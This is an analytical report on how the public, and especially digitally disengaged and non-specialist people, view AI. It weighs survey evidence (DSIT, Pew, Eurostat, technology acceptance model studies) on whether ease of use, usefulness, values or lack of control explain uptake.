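There is little direct evidence on whether people feel that AI is for them. The closest question in DSIT's recent survey is about science. Twenty-three percent of adults felt that science was "not for me", rising to 54% among people aged 85 or over. Forty percent of people with a degree felt connected to science and sought out information about it, compared with 7% of people with no qualifications. The same was true of 37% of men and 20% of women.

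The use of generative AI, which produces text, images or other material on request, also rises with education. In the previous three months, 75% of people with a degree had used it, compared with 48% of those with another qualification and 19% of those with none. People with less education may stay away from AI because it seems to belong to the educated, but the gap could equally arise because graduates have office jobs where a chatbot is useful. Age complicates the comparison further, since older people are less likely both to have qualifications and to use AI.

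Some people suspect that companies don't have them in mind. When Seaman and colleagues' participants discussed whether AI would include everyone, a few doubted that profit-driven businesses would make this a priority. One man aged 18 to 24 said, "It's a dream, it'd be great," but wasn't sure it would ever happen. Others expected that poorer households would not be able to afford the devices, that cities would get them before the countryside, and that some patients would still need a telephone line to reach their doctor. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) also notes that some uses of AI raise particular concerns among people on lower incomes and people from minority ethnic groups.

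People in disadvantaged groups aren't always pessimistic about AI. In the online part of DSIT's tracker, the odds of expecting AI to benefit them personally were almost twice as high for Black and Asian respondents as for white respondents, after adjusting for age, gender, education and region. A group may have good reason to worry about a particular use, such as face recognition by the police, and still be hopeful about AI in general.

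An easier tool could partly change this view. Someone who believes that AI is for people who are good with computers may drop the belief after using a tool she only has to speak to. She may also drop it on learning that she has used AI for years, as the workshop participants did. However, many of them concluded from that discovery that companies should tell people when a product contains AI, so that they can decide whether to use it. A better screen or voice will also not help if the obstacle is the price.

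### "It won't benefit me"

DSIT asked people to rate the impact they expected AI to have on society, and on them personally, from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The results, in percent, were as follows:

| UK sample, July–August 2024 | Society: positive | Society: negative | Oneself: positive | Oneself: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online (4,947 people) | 43 | 33 | 39 | 29 |
| Digitally disengaged, by telephone (77 people) | 43 | 34 | 17 | 51 |

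Digitally disengaged people were as hopeful as everyone else about AI's effect on society, but less hopeful than the online sample about its effect on their own lives. Three times as many of them expected personal harm as expected personal benefit, and one in five chose 0, the worst possible score.

Only 77 people in the telephone sample answered these questions. The margin of error from sampling is about 8 points either way for the 17% and 11 points for the 51%, and weighting widens both. The lead of hope over fear for society, 43% to 34%, could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 17% and 43% is unlikely to be. DSIT also warns against closely comparing the two samples, because people may answer differently over the telephone than on a screen. It did not ask about personal impact in earlier waves, so nobody can tell whether the split is new.

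The benefits that older people see in AI may help explain the split. In DSIT's recent survey, people chose from a list of ways AI might benefit society. Those aged 25 to 54 most often chose freeing up people's time, those aged 65 to 74 chose help in tackling crime (38%), and those aged 75 to 84 chose better diagnosis and treatment of illness (39%). The oldest group most often answered "don't know". People mostly save time by using AI themselves, but a patient can benefit from an AI diagnosis without touching a computer. Similarly, 55% of digitally disengaged people in the tracker thought AI would be good for monitoring climate change, about the same share as among online respondents. Many people who make little use of digital technology seem to believe in AI's benefits but expect hospitals, the police and scientists to be the ones using it.

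This makes the pessimism about themselves rather odd, since a person of 80 has more to gain from better diagnosis than most. Perhaps "you personally" made people think of gadgets they would have to operate, or of services they would lose. When Savanta asked digitally disengaged people about the risks of data use, 88% were worried that some people would be unable to access services. A pensioner whose bank has replaced its branch with an app has already seen that a new technology can be good for many people but bad for him.

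DSIT used regression, which estimates the link between one characteristic and an answer while holding others constant, to find out who expects to benefit personally from AI. The regression covered only the online sample because the telephone sample was too small. Women had lower odds than men of expecting a positive impact on themselves (odds ratio 0.69), and people without a degree had lower odds than graduates (0.65). Each additional ten years of age multiplied the odds by 0.84. People who said they couldn't explain AI had half the odds of those who said they could (0.50), about the same difference as forty years of age. For someone who would otherwise have a 45% chance of expecting a benefit, halving the odds reduces the chance to about 29%.

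The same characteristics were associated with lower expectations of what AI would do for society, though the link with being unable to explain AI was slightly weaker (0.58). This fits the idea that people expect less from something they feel they don't understand. But DSIT's measure is a self-rating, so it partly reflects confidence and interest.

Making AI easier to use could change the minds of people who expect no benefit from it, if they would benefit and difficulty is stopping them. A man over 65 in Seaman and colleagues' workshops said, "I'm disabled, and so I'm hoping it will make my life easier." Ease doesn't help people who have no use for the tool, which is a common reason for not using AI. It also doesn't address the concerns of people who expect AI to harm them, as half of the digitally disengaged did.

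### "I have no say in it"

People can be subject to AI without using it. A claimant doesn't choose whether a government office uses an algorithm to check her claim, and she may never find out. Ada Lovelace Institute researchers found that 59% of people in the UK were concerned about AI determining who is eligible for welfare benefits such as Universal Credit, up from 44% in 2022/23.

Digitally disengaged people feel this lack of control strongly. In the tracker's telephone interviews, 91% were concerned that computers would make important decisions without human input, and 89% that individuals wouldn't have enough choice about when organisations share their data. Only 19% trusted big technology companies to let them make decisions about how their data is used, and 9% trusted social media companies to do so. The figure for the government was 29%, compared with 41% in the online sample. Each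 trust question went to fewer than 100 people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the concern is too widespread for that to matter much.

These people may also be the least likely to know whom to complain to. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces British data protection law, and 57% of people online had heard of it (ICO, 2025). Awareness was significantly lower among the digitally disengaged, and it had not grown.

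In Seaman and colleagues' workshops, people who found their devices easy to use and helpful were still troubled by having no say over AI. They asked for a human able to switch it off, a regulator, and the option of not using it. A man aged 25 to 34 who kept seeing advertisements for things he had talked about said, "It's like someone is always listening to you." Some participants knew that their phones could listen but didn't know how to turn the microphone off. A man over 65 said, "I don't mind being recommended things, but I want to choose it."

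Mallouhy's interviewees were mostly worried about what happens to the information they hand over. One professional, asked about uploading documents, always wondered, "Who can see this?" The same person advised developers, "For every new step you take, take three steps in control." Mallouhy calls this attitude conditional acceptance, meaning that people use AI for its practical benefits but set conditions, such as confidentiality and human oversight of serious decisions. In the survey, 62% firmly supported stronger regulation and another 24% wanted it in certain areas. Firm support was 56% among daily users and 76% among those who used AI several times a week. The sample is too small and unrepresentative to show that heavy use increases the wish for control, but most frequent users still wanted stronger regulation.

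Making AI easier to use doesn't give people more say over it, and can even give them less. People can easily avoid a chatbot on a website, but a summary that appears above every set of search results takes no effort to use and is harder to refuse. For ease of use to help here, companies would have to make the controls easier too, for example with an obvious button that turns the AI off or a simple way to ask for a person. One man in Seaman and colleagues' workshops said that being able to delete his data, or to ask what a company held on him, would probably make him a little more confident.

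### Experts and the public

AI experts are much more likely than the public to expect AI to be beneficial, which is consistent with the idea that AI feels distant mainly to people who don't understand it. In the second half of 2024, the Pew Research Center asked the same questions of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in the United States, whom it found through lists of people who had presented or written papers for AI conferences. Seventy-six percent of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Among the public, 43% thought it would harm them. Fifty-six percent of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the following twenty years.

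The experts were probably right to expect more from AI for themselves, because people who build it earn a good living from it. Their higher expectations therefore don't show that the public has failed to understand something. Nearly equal shares of the experts (57%) and the public (55%) wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Knowing how a system works evidently doesn't give a person power over the organisations that use it.

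*Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes a German study of how the public and AI experts weigh the benefits and risks of AI. Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University published the study in the journal *AI & SOCIETY*. In early 2023 they surveyed 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academics working on AI, most of them in Germany and the Netherlands. Each participant judged a random selection from 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years, such as tutoring students, making people lonelier or destroying humanity. They rated how likely, risky and beneficial each one was, and how good or bad it would be overall.

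On average, the experts thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. When judging a scenario overall, they also gave about three times as much weight to its benefits as to its risks, so they could still approve of a useful but risky application. The public gave risks much more weight than the experts did. An expert and a non-specialist could agree on how useful and how dangerous a self-driving car is and still disagree on whether it is a good thing, and teaching the non-specialist more about cars wouldn't settle that disagreement.

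The experts' ratings also varied widely between scenarios, while the public rated nearly all of them at a similar level of general concern. One might expect this if most people can't tell one use of AI from another. Both groups, however, approved of AI making medical diagnoses and saw its misuse by criminals as a serious danger.

Interviews show more common ground between experts and the public than surveys do. For *Reflection of its Creators*, a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. The interviews were semi-structured, with prepared questions and room to follow up on answers. Two themes, humanness and ethics, dominated in both groups. Interviewees used humanness, the traits that people think set humans apart from other intelligent things, to explain what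 AI is and isn't like. When they discussed ethics, they talked about AI as something that people make and use. Experts and non-experts held similar views but worded them slightly differently.

This result is compatible with the surveys, which measured something else. Jensen and colleagues studied which ideas people use to think about AI, and a group of 25 is too small to show how common an opinion is. Pew and the German researchers measured how much good and harm people expect from AI. A non-specialist and an engineer may both believe that a machine lacks human judgment and that its makers are responsible for it, yet the engineer may be far more hopeful about AI's effects.

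### Values as a rival explanation

Many people who are uneasy about AI may understand it well enough and simply disapprove. On this view, describing AI as distant is condescending because it treats a disagreement about values or interests as a gap that better explanation or design could close. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence for this objection. It reports a survey of 3,524 US adults from an online panel and 425 students finishing an AI course in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech. The survey took place in April and May 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Most of the students had full-time technical jobs, though only 12% worked directly in AI.

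O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured four values, using four statements for each. Individualists think people should look after themselves without help or interference from society. Egalitarians want more equality between groups. Risk-averse people avoid everyday risks, and techno-sceptics are uncomfortable with new technology and suspicious of its developers. The researchers then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several links at once. In the model, background and values influence how much benefit people expect from AI, and all three influence whether they support its use and its regulation.

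Adding people's values to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 13% to 27% for expected personal benefit, and from 11% to 26% for expected benefit to society. Techno-sceptics expected less from AI and supported its use less, while individualists supported it more. Egalitarians and risk-averse people were also more supportive, which is surprising because they are usually more wary of new technologies.

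The technology workers were far more positive about AI than the public, by 1.04 points on a five-point scale for expected personal benefit and 1.17 points for supporting its use. They were also younger, richer, more often male, less sceptical of technology and less individualistic. Some of the gap between experts and the public may come from the kind of people who go into technology rather than what they learn there.

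Even so, the study doesn't show that values explain unease better than distance does. Two of the four statements that measure techno-scepticism are "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies" and "I am worried about where all this technology is leading". People who agree with these are reporting unease, so it isn't surprising that their answers predict unease about AI. The model also leaves out how familiar people were with AI, although the researchers had asked them. DSIT's regressions include whether people feel able to explain AI, but not their values. Finding out which matters more would require an analysis that includes both. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also assumed the direction of the links, and they acknowledge that a model with different assumptions could fit the data equally well.

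People's opinions of AI don't always match their interests. As one would predict, people with higher incomes and analytical jobs expected more personal benefit from AI. But manual workers also expected more benefit than others when asked about AI that automates work, perhaps because many Americans think automation threatens other people's jobs more than their own.

In this study, about 45% of Americans expected AI to benefit them personally, and about the same share expected it to benefit society. The researchers found no significant difference between the two for any of the six uses they asked about, from medical diagnosis to autonomous weapons. In the UK tracker's online sample, the gap was small, with 39% expecting a personal benefit and 43% a benefit to society. The gap was wide among the people Savanta had to telephone. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may not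 represent Americans who are uncomfortable with technology, so they may have missed people who think AI will benefit society but not them.

The objection is strongest when people understand an application and oppose it on principle, like the workshop participant who was against self-driving cars because she considers driving a life skill. It is weaker when people say AI won't benefit them, because that is a claim about their interests, and an easier tool could make it false for some of them. How much say people want over AI seems to depend little on whether they like it. People who expected to benefit were much more supportive of using AI, but this expectation had far less to do with whether they wanted someone to manage or regulate it. Support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points between the public and the technology workers. If a tool convinced the retired teacher that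 it was useful, she would probably still want about as much control as before.

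## What ease of use is and how much of acceptance it explains

Even when an easier tool could help someone, its ease of use may matter less than whether it does anything she wants. Researchers have tried to separate these two influences since the 1980s, when companies were buying software that many of their employees did not use.

*Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) defined the two beliefs that most of this research still uses. Perceived usefulness is how far a person believes that using a system "would enhance his or her job performance", and perceived ease of use is how far they believe that using it would be "free of effort". Davis was writing about offices, so researchers who study AI at home have to broaden his definition of usefulness to cover anything a person wants done, from planning a meal to understanding a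 hospital letter.

Both are beliefs, so they can be wrong. The retired teacher may think a chatbot would be hard for her to use even if it wouldn't be, and a simpler design would change her mind only if she tried it or heard about it from someone.

To measure these beliefs, Davis asked people how likely various statements were to be true. Some were about usefulness, such as that the program would let them finish tasks more quickly and would make their job easier. Others were about ease of use, such as that they would find the program easy to learn and easy to get to do what they wanted. The wording has hardly changed since. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), a survey of software developers at small and medium-sized Italian companies, includes the statement "Learning how to use GenAI tools is easy for me".

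Davis tested his statements on two groups. At an IBM laboratory in Toronto, 112 employees rated an e-mail system and a text editor and reported how much they used them. In Boston, 40 evening business students spent about an hour with two graphics programs and predicted how much they would use them at work. In both groups, usefulness correlated more strongly with use than ease of use did. The correlations with reported use in Toronto were 0.63 for usefulness and 0.45 for ease, and those with predicted use in Boston were 0.85 and 0.59.

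Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that it accounts for, so in Toronto usefulness accounted for about 40% of the differences in use and ease for about 20%. These shares overlap, because people who found a program easy also tended to find it useful. When Davis allowed for usefulness, most of the link between ease and use disappeared. He suggested that ease leads to use largely by making a program seem more useful. For example, an employee who spends less time struggling with a chart program finishes more charts, so she finds the program more useful. Davis also thought that people would put up with a difficult program if it did something they needed, but wouldn't use one that didn't, however easy it was.

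### The model as two equations

In the model, as Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023), in *Technology Acceptance Model*, summarise it, people's use of a technology depends on their intention to use it, and their intention depends on the two beliefs. Let *E* stand for how easy a person thinks a tool is, *U* for how useful she thinks it is, and *I* for how strongly she intends to use it. Then:

*U* = *a* × *E* + other influences

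*I* = *b* × *E* + *c* × *U* + other influences

The coefficient *a* is the change in usefulness that goes with one more point of ease. In the equation for intention, *b* is the direct effect of ease when usefulness stays the same, and *c* is the effect of usefulness when ease stays the same. Substituting the equation for *U* into the one for *I* gives the total effect of ease, *b* + *a* × *c*.

Suppose the doctor's surgery with the AI telephone line surveys its patients about the line on seven-point scales and finds that *a* is 0.40, *b* is 0.10 and *c* is 0.50. The surgery then simplifies the line, and patients rate it one point easier to use. If the coefficients are causal, their intention to use it rises by 0.10 directly. They also find it 0.40 points more useful, perhaps because they reach the right person sooner, and this raises their intention by another 0.40 × 0.50, or 0.20. The total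 effect is 0.30, two-thirds of it through usefulness. If the surgery instead let the line book appointments, and patients rated it one point more useful as a result, their intention would rise by 0.50.

These coefficients are averages and can be badly wrong for particular people. A patient who has no reason to ring gains nothing from a simpler line, so for her *a* is close to zero. The equations also give every step on the scale the same weight. Going from 1 to 2 for ease may let a man with poor hearing use the line at all, while going from 6 to 7 may save a confident caller two seconds. A coefficient calculated mainly from confident callers would be too small for the man with poor hearing.

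Later versions of the model added other influences, as Santini, Bui and colleagues (2026) recount in *Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption*. A version from 2000 added other people's opinions and the wish to make a good impression, and one from 2008 added playfulness and anxiety about computers. In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues merged several rival models into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). They renamed usefulness "performance expectancy" and ease "effort expectancy". They also added social influence, meaning whether people who matter to someone think she should use the technology, and facilitating conditions, such as having the necessary equipment and knowledge. A 2012 revision for consumers added enjoyment, price and habit. The Italian survey of developers measured social influence with statements such as "People whose opinions I value prefer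 that I use GenAI tools", but its researchers left it out of their final model. For a non-specialist, help from a grandson who sets up the phone and answers questions could matter more than a better screen.

### What surveys about AI have found

Surveys that apply the model to AI generally find that people who consider AI easy to use and useful are keener to use it, but the results differ on which belief matters more. In *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, Choung, David and Ross (2022) found that ease mattered more. They added trust and attitude to the model and tested it twice. They surveyed 312 students at a large Midwestern university about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa in late 2020, and 640 US adults from an online panel about smart technologies in general in April 2021.

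Koul and Eydgahi (2018), in *Utilizing technology acceptance model (TAM) for driverless car technology adoption*, found the opposite. They emailed a questionnaire to employees of an American truck accessories manufacturer and analysed 377 of the 567 responses. Employees read a definition of a driverless car, looked at a picture and watched a short video before answering.

Both studies measured intention rather than use. In the table, 0 means no link with intention, and larger numbers mean a stronger one:

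| Study | Technology | Figure | Ease | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choung and colleagues, 312 students | Voice assistants | Direct effect | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| | | Total effect | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Choung and colleagues, 640 adults | Smart technologies | Direct effect | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| | | Total effect | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Koul and Eydgahi, 377 employees | Driverless cars | Correlation | 0.39 | 0.78 |
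| | | Effect with other predictors held constant | 0.12 | 0.73 |

Choung and colleagues conclude that ease has the greater impact, perhaps because people expect AI to be complicated. That conclusion rests on the total effects, which depend on the order in which they arranged the beliefs. They placed ease first, so it influences trust, usefulness, attitude and finally intention. In the student survey, about 0.19 of its total effect was direct, 0.16 ran through attitude, 0.17 through usefulness and 0.12 through trust. As a result, nearly everything ease has in common with the other beliefs counts as an effect of ease.

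Usefulness comes later in the chain, so its total effect leaves out whatever it shares with ease and trust. If the researchers had put usefulness first, the ranking would probably have reversed. The coefficients they published for the students imply that usefulness had a higher simple correlation with intention than ease did.

For driverless cars, usefulness was by any measure a far stronger predictor of intention than ease of use. The published test statistics imply that usefulness explained about 46% of the differences in intention that the other predictors left unexplained, and ease about 1%. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* wrongly reports ease as the stronger predictor in this study. Ease probably mattered little because the passenger in a fully driverless car has almost nothing to operate. The statements about usefulness also covered many topics, including safety, traffic, stress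 and the mobility of people who can't drive.

Reviews that pool many surveys confirm that the importance of ease varies widely. *A Meta-analysis of College Students' Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined 27 studies covering 33,833 people. The pooled correlation with intention to use the tools was 0.389 for usefulness and 0.576 for attitude. For ease of use, sixteen results ranged from −0.096 to 0.739. In the lowest result, students who found the tools easier were very slightly less keen to use them, and in the highest, ease accounted for more than half of the variation in intention.

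Santini and colleagues pooled 30 studies of ChatGPT, with more than 14,000 respondents in 16 countries. Overall, people who found ChatGPT easy to use or useful had more favourable attitudes towards it and stronger intentions to use it. But some individual studies found that ease or usefulness had no direct effect on intention, while others found a strong effect. People who enjoyed ChatGPT, found its answers credible or knew others who favoured it were more likely to think it easy to use and useful. These relationships also varied with gender, national culture and how innovative a country is, so the studies may conflict partly because they surveyed different people.

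Other reviews disagree about how the beliefs lead to acceptance. *Understanding factors influencing AI adoption in education* pools 17 studies and reports both direct and indirect effects within the original model. *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) pools 40 studies and finds that usefulness affected acceptance indirectly, through trust and attitudes. This suggests that the original model leaves out something important about AI, since a person can find a chatbot useful and still not want to depend on it.

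No single figure captures how much of acceptance ease of use explains. Taken alone, ease accounted for about 15% of the differences in intention to use driverless cars. Judging by the total effects, it accounted for roughly 40% of the differences in intention among the students Choung and colleagues studied and half among the adults. Much of what ease explains in these figures is shared with usefulness. For driverless cars, ease explained almost nothing more once usefulness was in the model.

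High ratings for ease also don't guarantee acceptance. *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (Zhou, Hoda and Ling, 2026) reports a survey of 275 Australian adults, 83.3% of whom believed they could quickly learn to use AI-based healthcare tools. Only 64.4% said they were likely to consent to AI-generated medical summaries, so at least about a fifth of the sample felt able to learn the tools but didn't say they were likely to consent to the summaries. We can learn little about non-specialists from this sample, because 94.2% rated their technology skills as intermediate or advanced. Among people who find video calls difficult, probably far fewer would expect to learn the tools quickly.

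### Objections to the evidence

The model predicts what people intend to do better than what they do. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, 1989) followed 107 business students who had access to a word processor. Their intentions after a one-hour introduction correlated at only 0.35 with how much they used it over the next 14 weeks, so intentions accounted for about an eighth of the variation in use. At the end of the 14 weeks, the correlation between intention and use was 0.63, but by then the students were largely describing a habit.

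Ease of use had a small effect on the students' intentions, and that effect faded over the 14 weeks. At the end, usefulness accounted for more than half the differences in intention. This makes sense if people stop minding a program's quirks once they have learned them. Ease may then matter most to people who haven't started using a program, and many non-specialists haven't started using AI. A survey of regular users would miss the effect of ease on these people.

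Researchers have long known about the gap between intention and use. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, a 1996 test of the model, measured people's actual use of an e-mail system instead of asking them about it. A decade later, Yousafzai, Foxall and Pallister (2007) reviewed the field in *Technology acceptance* and found that most studies still modelled intentions and self-reported use. They questioned whether this was justified, and whether the model works the same way where use is compulsory. A clerk whose employer has replaced the old system with an AI tool has to use it however hard she finds it, so her use is weak evidence of what she believes about it.

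Intention is close to acceptance, so these studies are more informative about acceptance than about use. But willingness to use an existing product differs from willingness to use an imaginary one. The employees in Koul and Eydgahi's study were judging a car they couldn't buy, and the researchers warn that stated intentions may be higher than actual adoption.

A more serious problem is that studies usually measure beliefs and intention with the same questionnaire. In the survey of Italian developers, one statement about usefulness is "I find GenAI tools useful in my daily work", and one about intention is "I will always try to use GenAI tools in my daily work". Agreeing with one and rejecting the other would be almost contradictory. Some of the correlation between usefulness and intention therefore comes from asking nearly the same question twice.

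As with the questions about magic and awe, a habit of agreeing with statements can create correlations between answers. Suppose ease, usefulness and intention were unrelated, but a quarter of the variation in each answer came from this habit or from a liking for technology. The three answers would still correlate at 0.25 with one another, which would look like a modest but real effect of ease on intention.

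The direction of the links is also uncertain. People who use a voice assistant every day learn its commands and come to find it easy, so use can lead to ease as well as the reverse. Choung and colleagues modeled trust as influencing usefulness, but they note that another study found support for the opposite direction.

These results also depend on who answers the surveys. Students and lecturers are easy for researchers to reach, and surveys of universities have multiplied. *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (2026), a review posted in July, found 119 suitable records from that year alone, all using the same statistical technique. Among Choung and colleagues' students, 96% had already used a voice assistant. Like other online surveys, their second one left out people without a computer or internet access, and they acknowledge that this biases it towards people who accept technology.

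Leaving out people who struggle raises the average ease ratings and can also hide how much ease matters. If nearly everyone in a sample finds a tool easy, ease can't explain much of why some want to use it and others don't. The link between ease and intention could therefore be weak among students but strong among people who rarely use digital technology. The studies could be underestimating the importance of ease for people without technical knowledge, even while asking about ease and intention in the same questionnaire inflates it for everyone else.

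### The chat window

More people without technical training have taken up ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late November 2022, than any other AI tool. Santini and colleagues cite a figure of over 200 million weekly users by August 2024, twice as many as a year earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all. Most of them can't be specialists, because there aren't that many specialists in the world.

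ChatGPT's chat window removed several kinds of effort at once. Santini and colleagues mention ChatGPT's simple interface and the fact that users don't have to install or set up anything. Before it appeared, people mostly used OpenAI's language models by writing code or through a page meant for developers. They also had to know how to phrase a request, because the earlier models continued whatever text they received. People who wanted a summary had to write something that a summary would naturally follow. With ChatGPT, they could ask for one as they would ask a colleague.

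There is a reasonable argument that ease of use caused the growth. OpenAI had offered programmers access to related models since 2020, and the public hardly noticed. Growth came suddenly when the company put a similar model behind a chat window. If the models' abilities were roughly the same and the interface was new, the interface looks like the cause.

But other things changed at the same time. ChatGPT was free, OpenAI had trained it to answer questions in conversation, and newspapers and television reported on it constantly. People could also see friends and colleagues using it, which UTAUT counts as social influence. Even if only the interface had changed, it would be hard to say how much of the effect was due to ease itself, since ease may work mainly by making a tool seem useful.

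Banks and shops had chatbots on their websites for years before 2022, and customers could type to them as easily as to ChatGPT. But many of these chatbots could handle only a short list of questions, and few people would have used them for anything else, so ease of use alone evidently wasn't enough. ChatGPT also didn't become much easier to type into between 2023 and 2026, when its audience grew severalfold. An easy tool can keep spreading by word of mouth, but growth on that scale probably also reflects better answers and more uses.

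The figures for use also leave out the many people who haven't used AI. Graduates in DSIT's recent survey were far more likely to have used generative AI than people with no qualifications, although the chat window is the same for both. Some non-users may have thought it would be difficult, and others may have had no use for it. To find out how much ease matters, researchers could randomly assign people to either a chat window or a clumsier way of reaching the same model, then record how much each group used it over several months. None of the surveys described above did anything like this.

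### Ease of asking and ease of checking

Someone using a chat window still has to know what to ask for, and an empty box gives her fewer clues than a menu would. She also has to include the details that matter. If the retired teacher asks a chatbot to write to the council about her tax bill, she may not think to mention that she lives alone, which in England would usually entitle her to a discount. The chatbot may ask, but if it doesn't, the letter will leave out her best argument.

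Judging the answer is harder. Suppose the letter cites a regulation. She got the letter in thirty seconds, but to find out whether the regulation exists and applies to her, she has to search the council's website and understand the rules. That could take longer than writing the letter herself. She might still truthfully give the chatbot the top score for ease, because the usual statements are about learning and operating a tool, not about how easily she could tell that it was wrong.

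This omission mattered less for the programs that Davis studied. In 1989, people using a graphics program could see whether a chart looked right, and people sending an e-mail knew what it said because they had written it. Most of the effort came before the result appeared, so a question about operating the program covered nearly all of it. A chatbot produces its result almost at once, and much of the remaining effort goes into checking it. Asking how easy a chatbot is to use therefore covers less of the work than the same question did for e-mail.

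People can find AI tools easy to use and still worry that the tools will make mistakes. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, only 12.7% of participants found AI-based healthcare tools confusing or difficult to use, but 62.9% worried that the tools might make errors that put their health at risk. At least 46% were confident that they could quickly learn to use such tools but also worried about these errors. Similarly, 71.6% expected to find an AI-generated summary easy to read and understand, but about three-quarters thought AI tools might omit or misrepresent important information.

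The participants also compared two summaries of a simulated conversation between a doctor and a patient's granddaughter, without knowing that GPT-4 had written one and a doctor the other. About 71% preferred the AI's summary, and 62% found it more empathetic. When asked which one came from AI, 53.8% chose correctly, hardly better than guessing. They mostly explained their choices by tone and style, such as whether a summary seemed to follow a template, and rarely mentioned clinical errors. This doesn't prove that they couldn't have found errors, since the test used one short conversation and nobody had planted mistakes in the summaries. But if people judge a text by how it sounds, they will find it hard to notice mistakes in fluent writing.

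Omissions are especially hard to spot. These participants had the conversation in front of them, but a patient at home has only her memory of the appointment. If the summary leaves out a warning about her tablets, she can't tell from the summary alone. She would need to compare it with a recording or transcript, which would take up most of the time the summary saved her.

How hard it is to check a chatbot's answer depends on the task. The teacher can tell at a glance whether a birthday poem is any good, and she can check a recipe scaled up from four people to eight by doubling the quantities. Medical and legal answers are harder to check, because she would need the knowledge she was asking the chatbot for. *Human Technology Interaction in Generative AI*, a review of 69 publications, finds that usefulness and ease of use are still central to whether people adopt generative AI, but it also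 lists curiosity, ambivalence and suspicion about AI-produced knowledge among their reactions. Such suspicion is reasonable when people can't easily check an answer.

Researchers could measure this by adding statements to the usual questionnaire, such as "It would be easy for me to tell when the answer is wrong". If people who agreed with it were much more willing to use AI for serious matters, the model's weak results for ease might come partly from measuring the wrong kind of ease. Designers could also make checking easier, for instance by showing which sentence of the transcript each line of a medical summary relies on.

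In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 88 percent of people said they would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed AI-generated summaries before sharing them. This would suit patients who can't judge a summary themselves, but it would give more work to doctors, who may have started using AI to save time on paperwork.

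## Not needing AI, not knowing how to use it, and not wanting it

Most surveys that test the technology acceptance model reach people who are already comfortable with digital tools, so they provide little evidence about people who avoid AI. Statistical offices in the European Union and the United Kingdom have begun to ask non-users for their reasons. The main ones are that they see no use for AI, don't feel able to use it, or object to it.

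Making chatbots easier to use would help only some of the people who don't use them. Suppose that three people have never used one. A retired plumber has no letters to write and nothing he wants summarised, so he would ignore even a simpler chatbot. A retired teacher would like help with a letter to the council but assumes that a chatbot would be too hard for her, so a simpler one would help. A translator could learn to use one in an afternoon, but she would refuse even a simpler one because she thinks companies trained chatbots on writers' work without permission.

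Many people have more than one of these reasons. Others have never heard of the tools, so they have had nothing to decide.

### A tool that takes no effort

Suppose a free chatbot helped people as soon as they wanted help, and they didn't have to install it, learn it or type anything. Anyone who still didn't use it would have some reason other than difficulty.

A simple rule shows who would start. A person uses a tool when

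*B* > *E* + *C*

where *B* is the benefit she expects, *E* is the effort, and *C* is how much she minds whatever she objects to. For the imaginary chatbot *E* is zero, so she uses it whenever *B* is greater than *C*. The teacher would start at once, since she expects some benefit and has no objection. The plumber expects no benefit, so nothing changes for him. The translator minds too much for any likely benefit to outweigh her objection.

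The rule also covers a kind of person who is easy to overlook. Suppose a woman writes four formal letters a year, and a chatbot would save her ten minutes on each. If she expects to spend two hours learning to use it, she would need three years to make up the time, so she is right not to bother. She would probably tell a pollster that she doesn't need AI, without mentioning difficulty. Yet she would use a chatbot that took no effort, because it would save her forty minutes a year. Some people who say they don't need AI are therefore weighing a small benefit against the effort.

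Removing all the effort could also put some people off. To help people before they typed anything, the chatbot would have to listen to them or watch what they did, and anyone worried about privacy would mind that more than typing. Checking the answers takes effort too. People could skip it only if the chatbot were always right, which would also win over those who avoid AI because it makes mistakes. But designers can't make a chatbot more accurate by simplifying the screen.

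### Eurostat's survey

In 2025, Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, first asked about generative AI in its yearly survey of how people use technology. National statistical offices questioned around 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 face to face, by telephone or online, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools*. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that a third of them had used generative AI in the previous three months. The share was 64% among people aged 16 to 24 and 7% among those aged 65 to 74.

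Non-users in Eurostat's survey chose their main reason for not using AI tools from a list of five. Sixty-four percent said they had no need for them, 14% didn't know how to use them, 9% didn't know they existed, and 7% had concerns about privacy, security or safety. The remaining 6% or so had some other reason. *Measuring how people use AI* (Attwenger, 2024), a presentation by a Eurostat employee who works on the survey, explains that it asked only for the main reason to spare respondents a longer questionnaire. EU rules limit the whole survey to 139 variables.

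On these figures, difficulty is the main obstacle for about one non-user in seven. However, some EU pages give much lower percentages for every reason, including 39% for no need. The two sets of figures come from the same answers:

| Main reason for not using generative AI, EU, 2025 | Percent of non-users | Percent of everyone aged 16 to 74 |
|---|---|---|
| No need | 64 | 39 |
| Did not know how to use the tools | 14 | 8 |
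| Did not know the tools existed | 9 | 5 |
| Privacy, security or safety | 7 | 4 |

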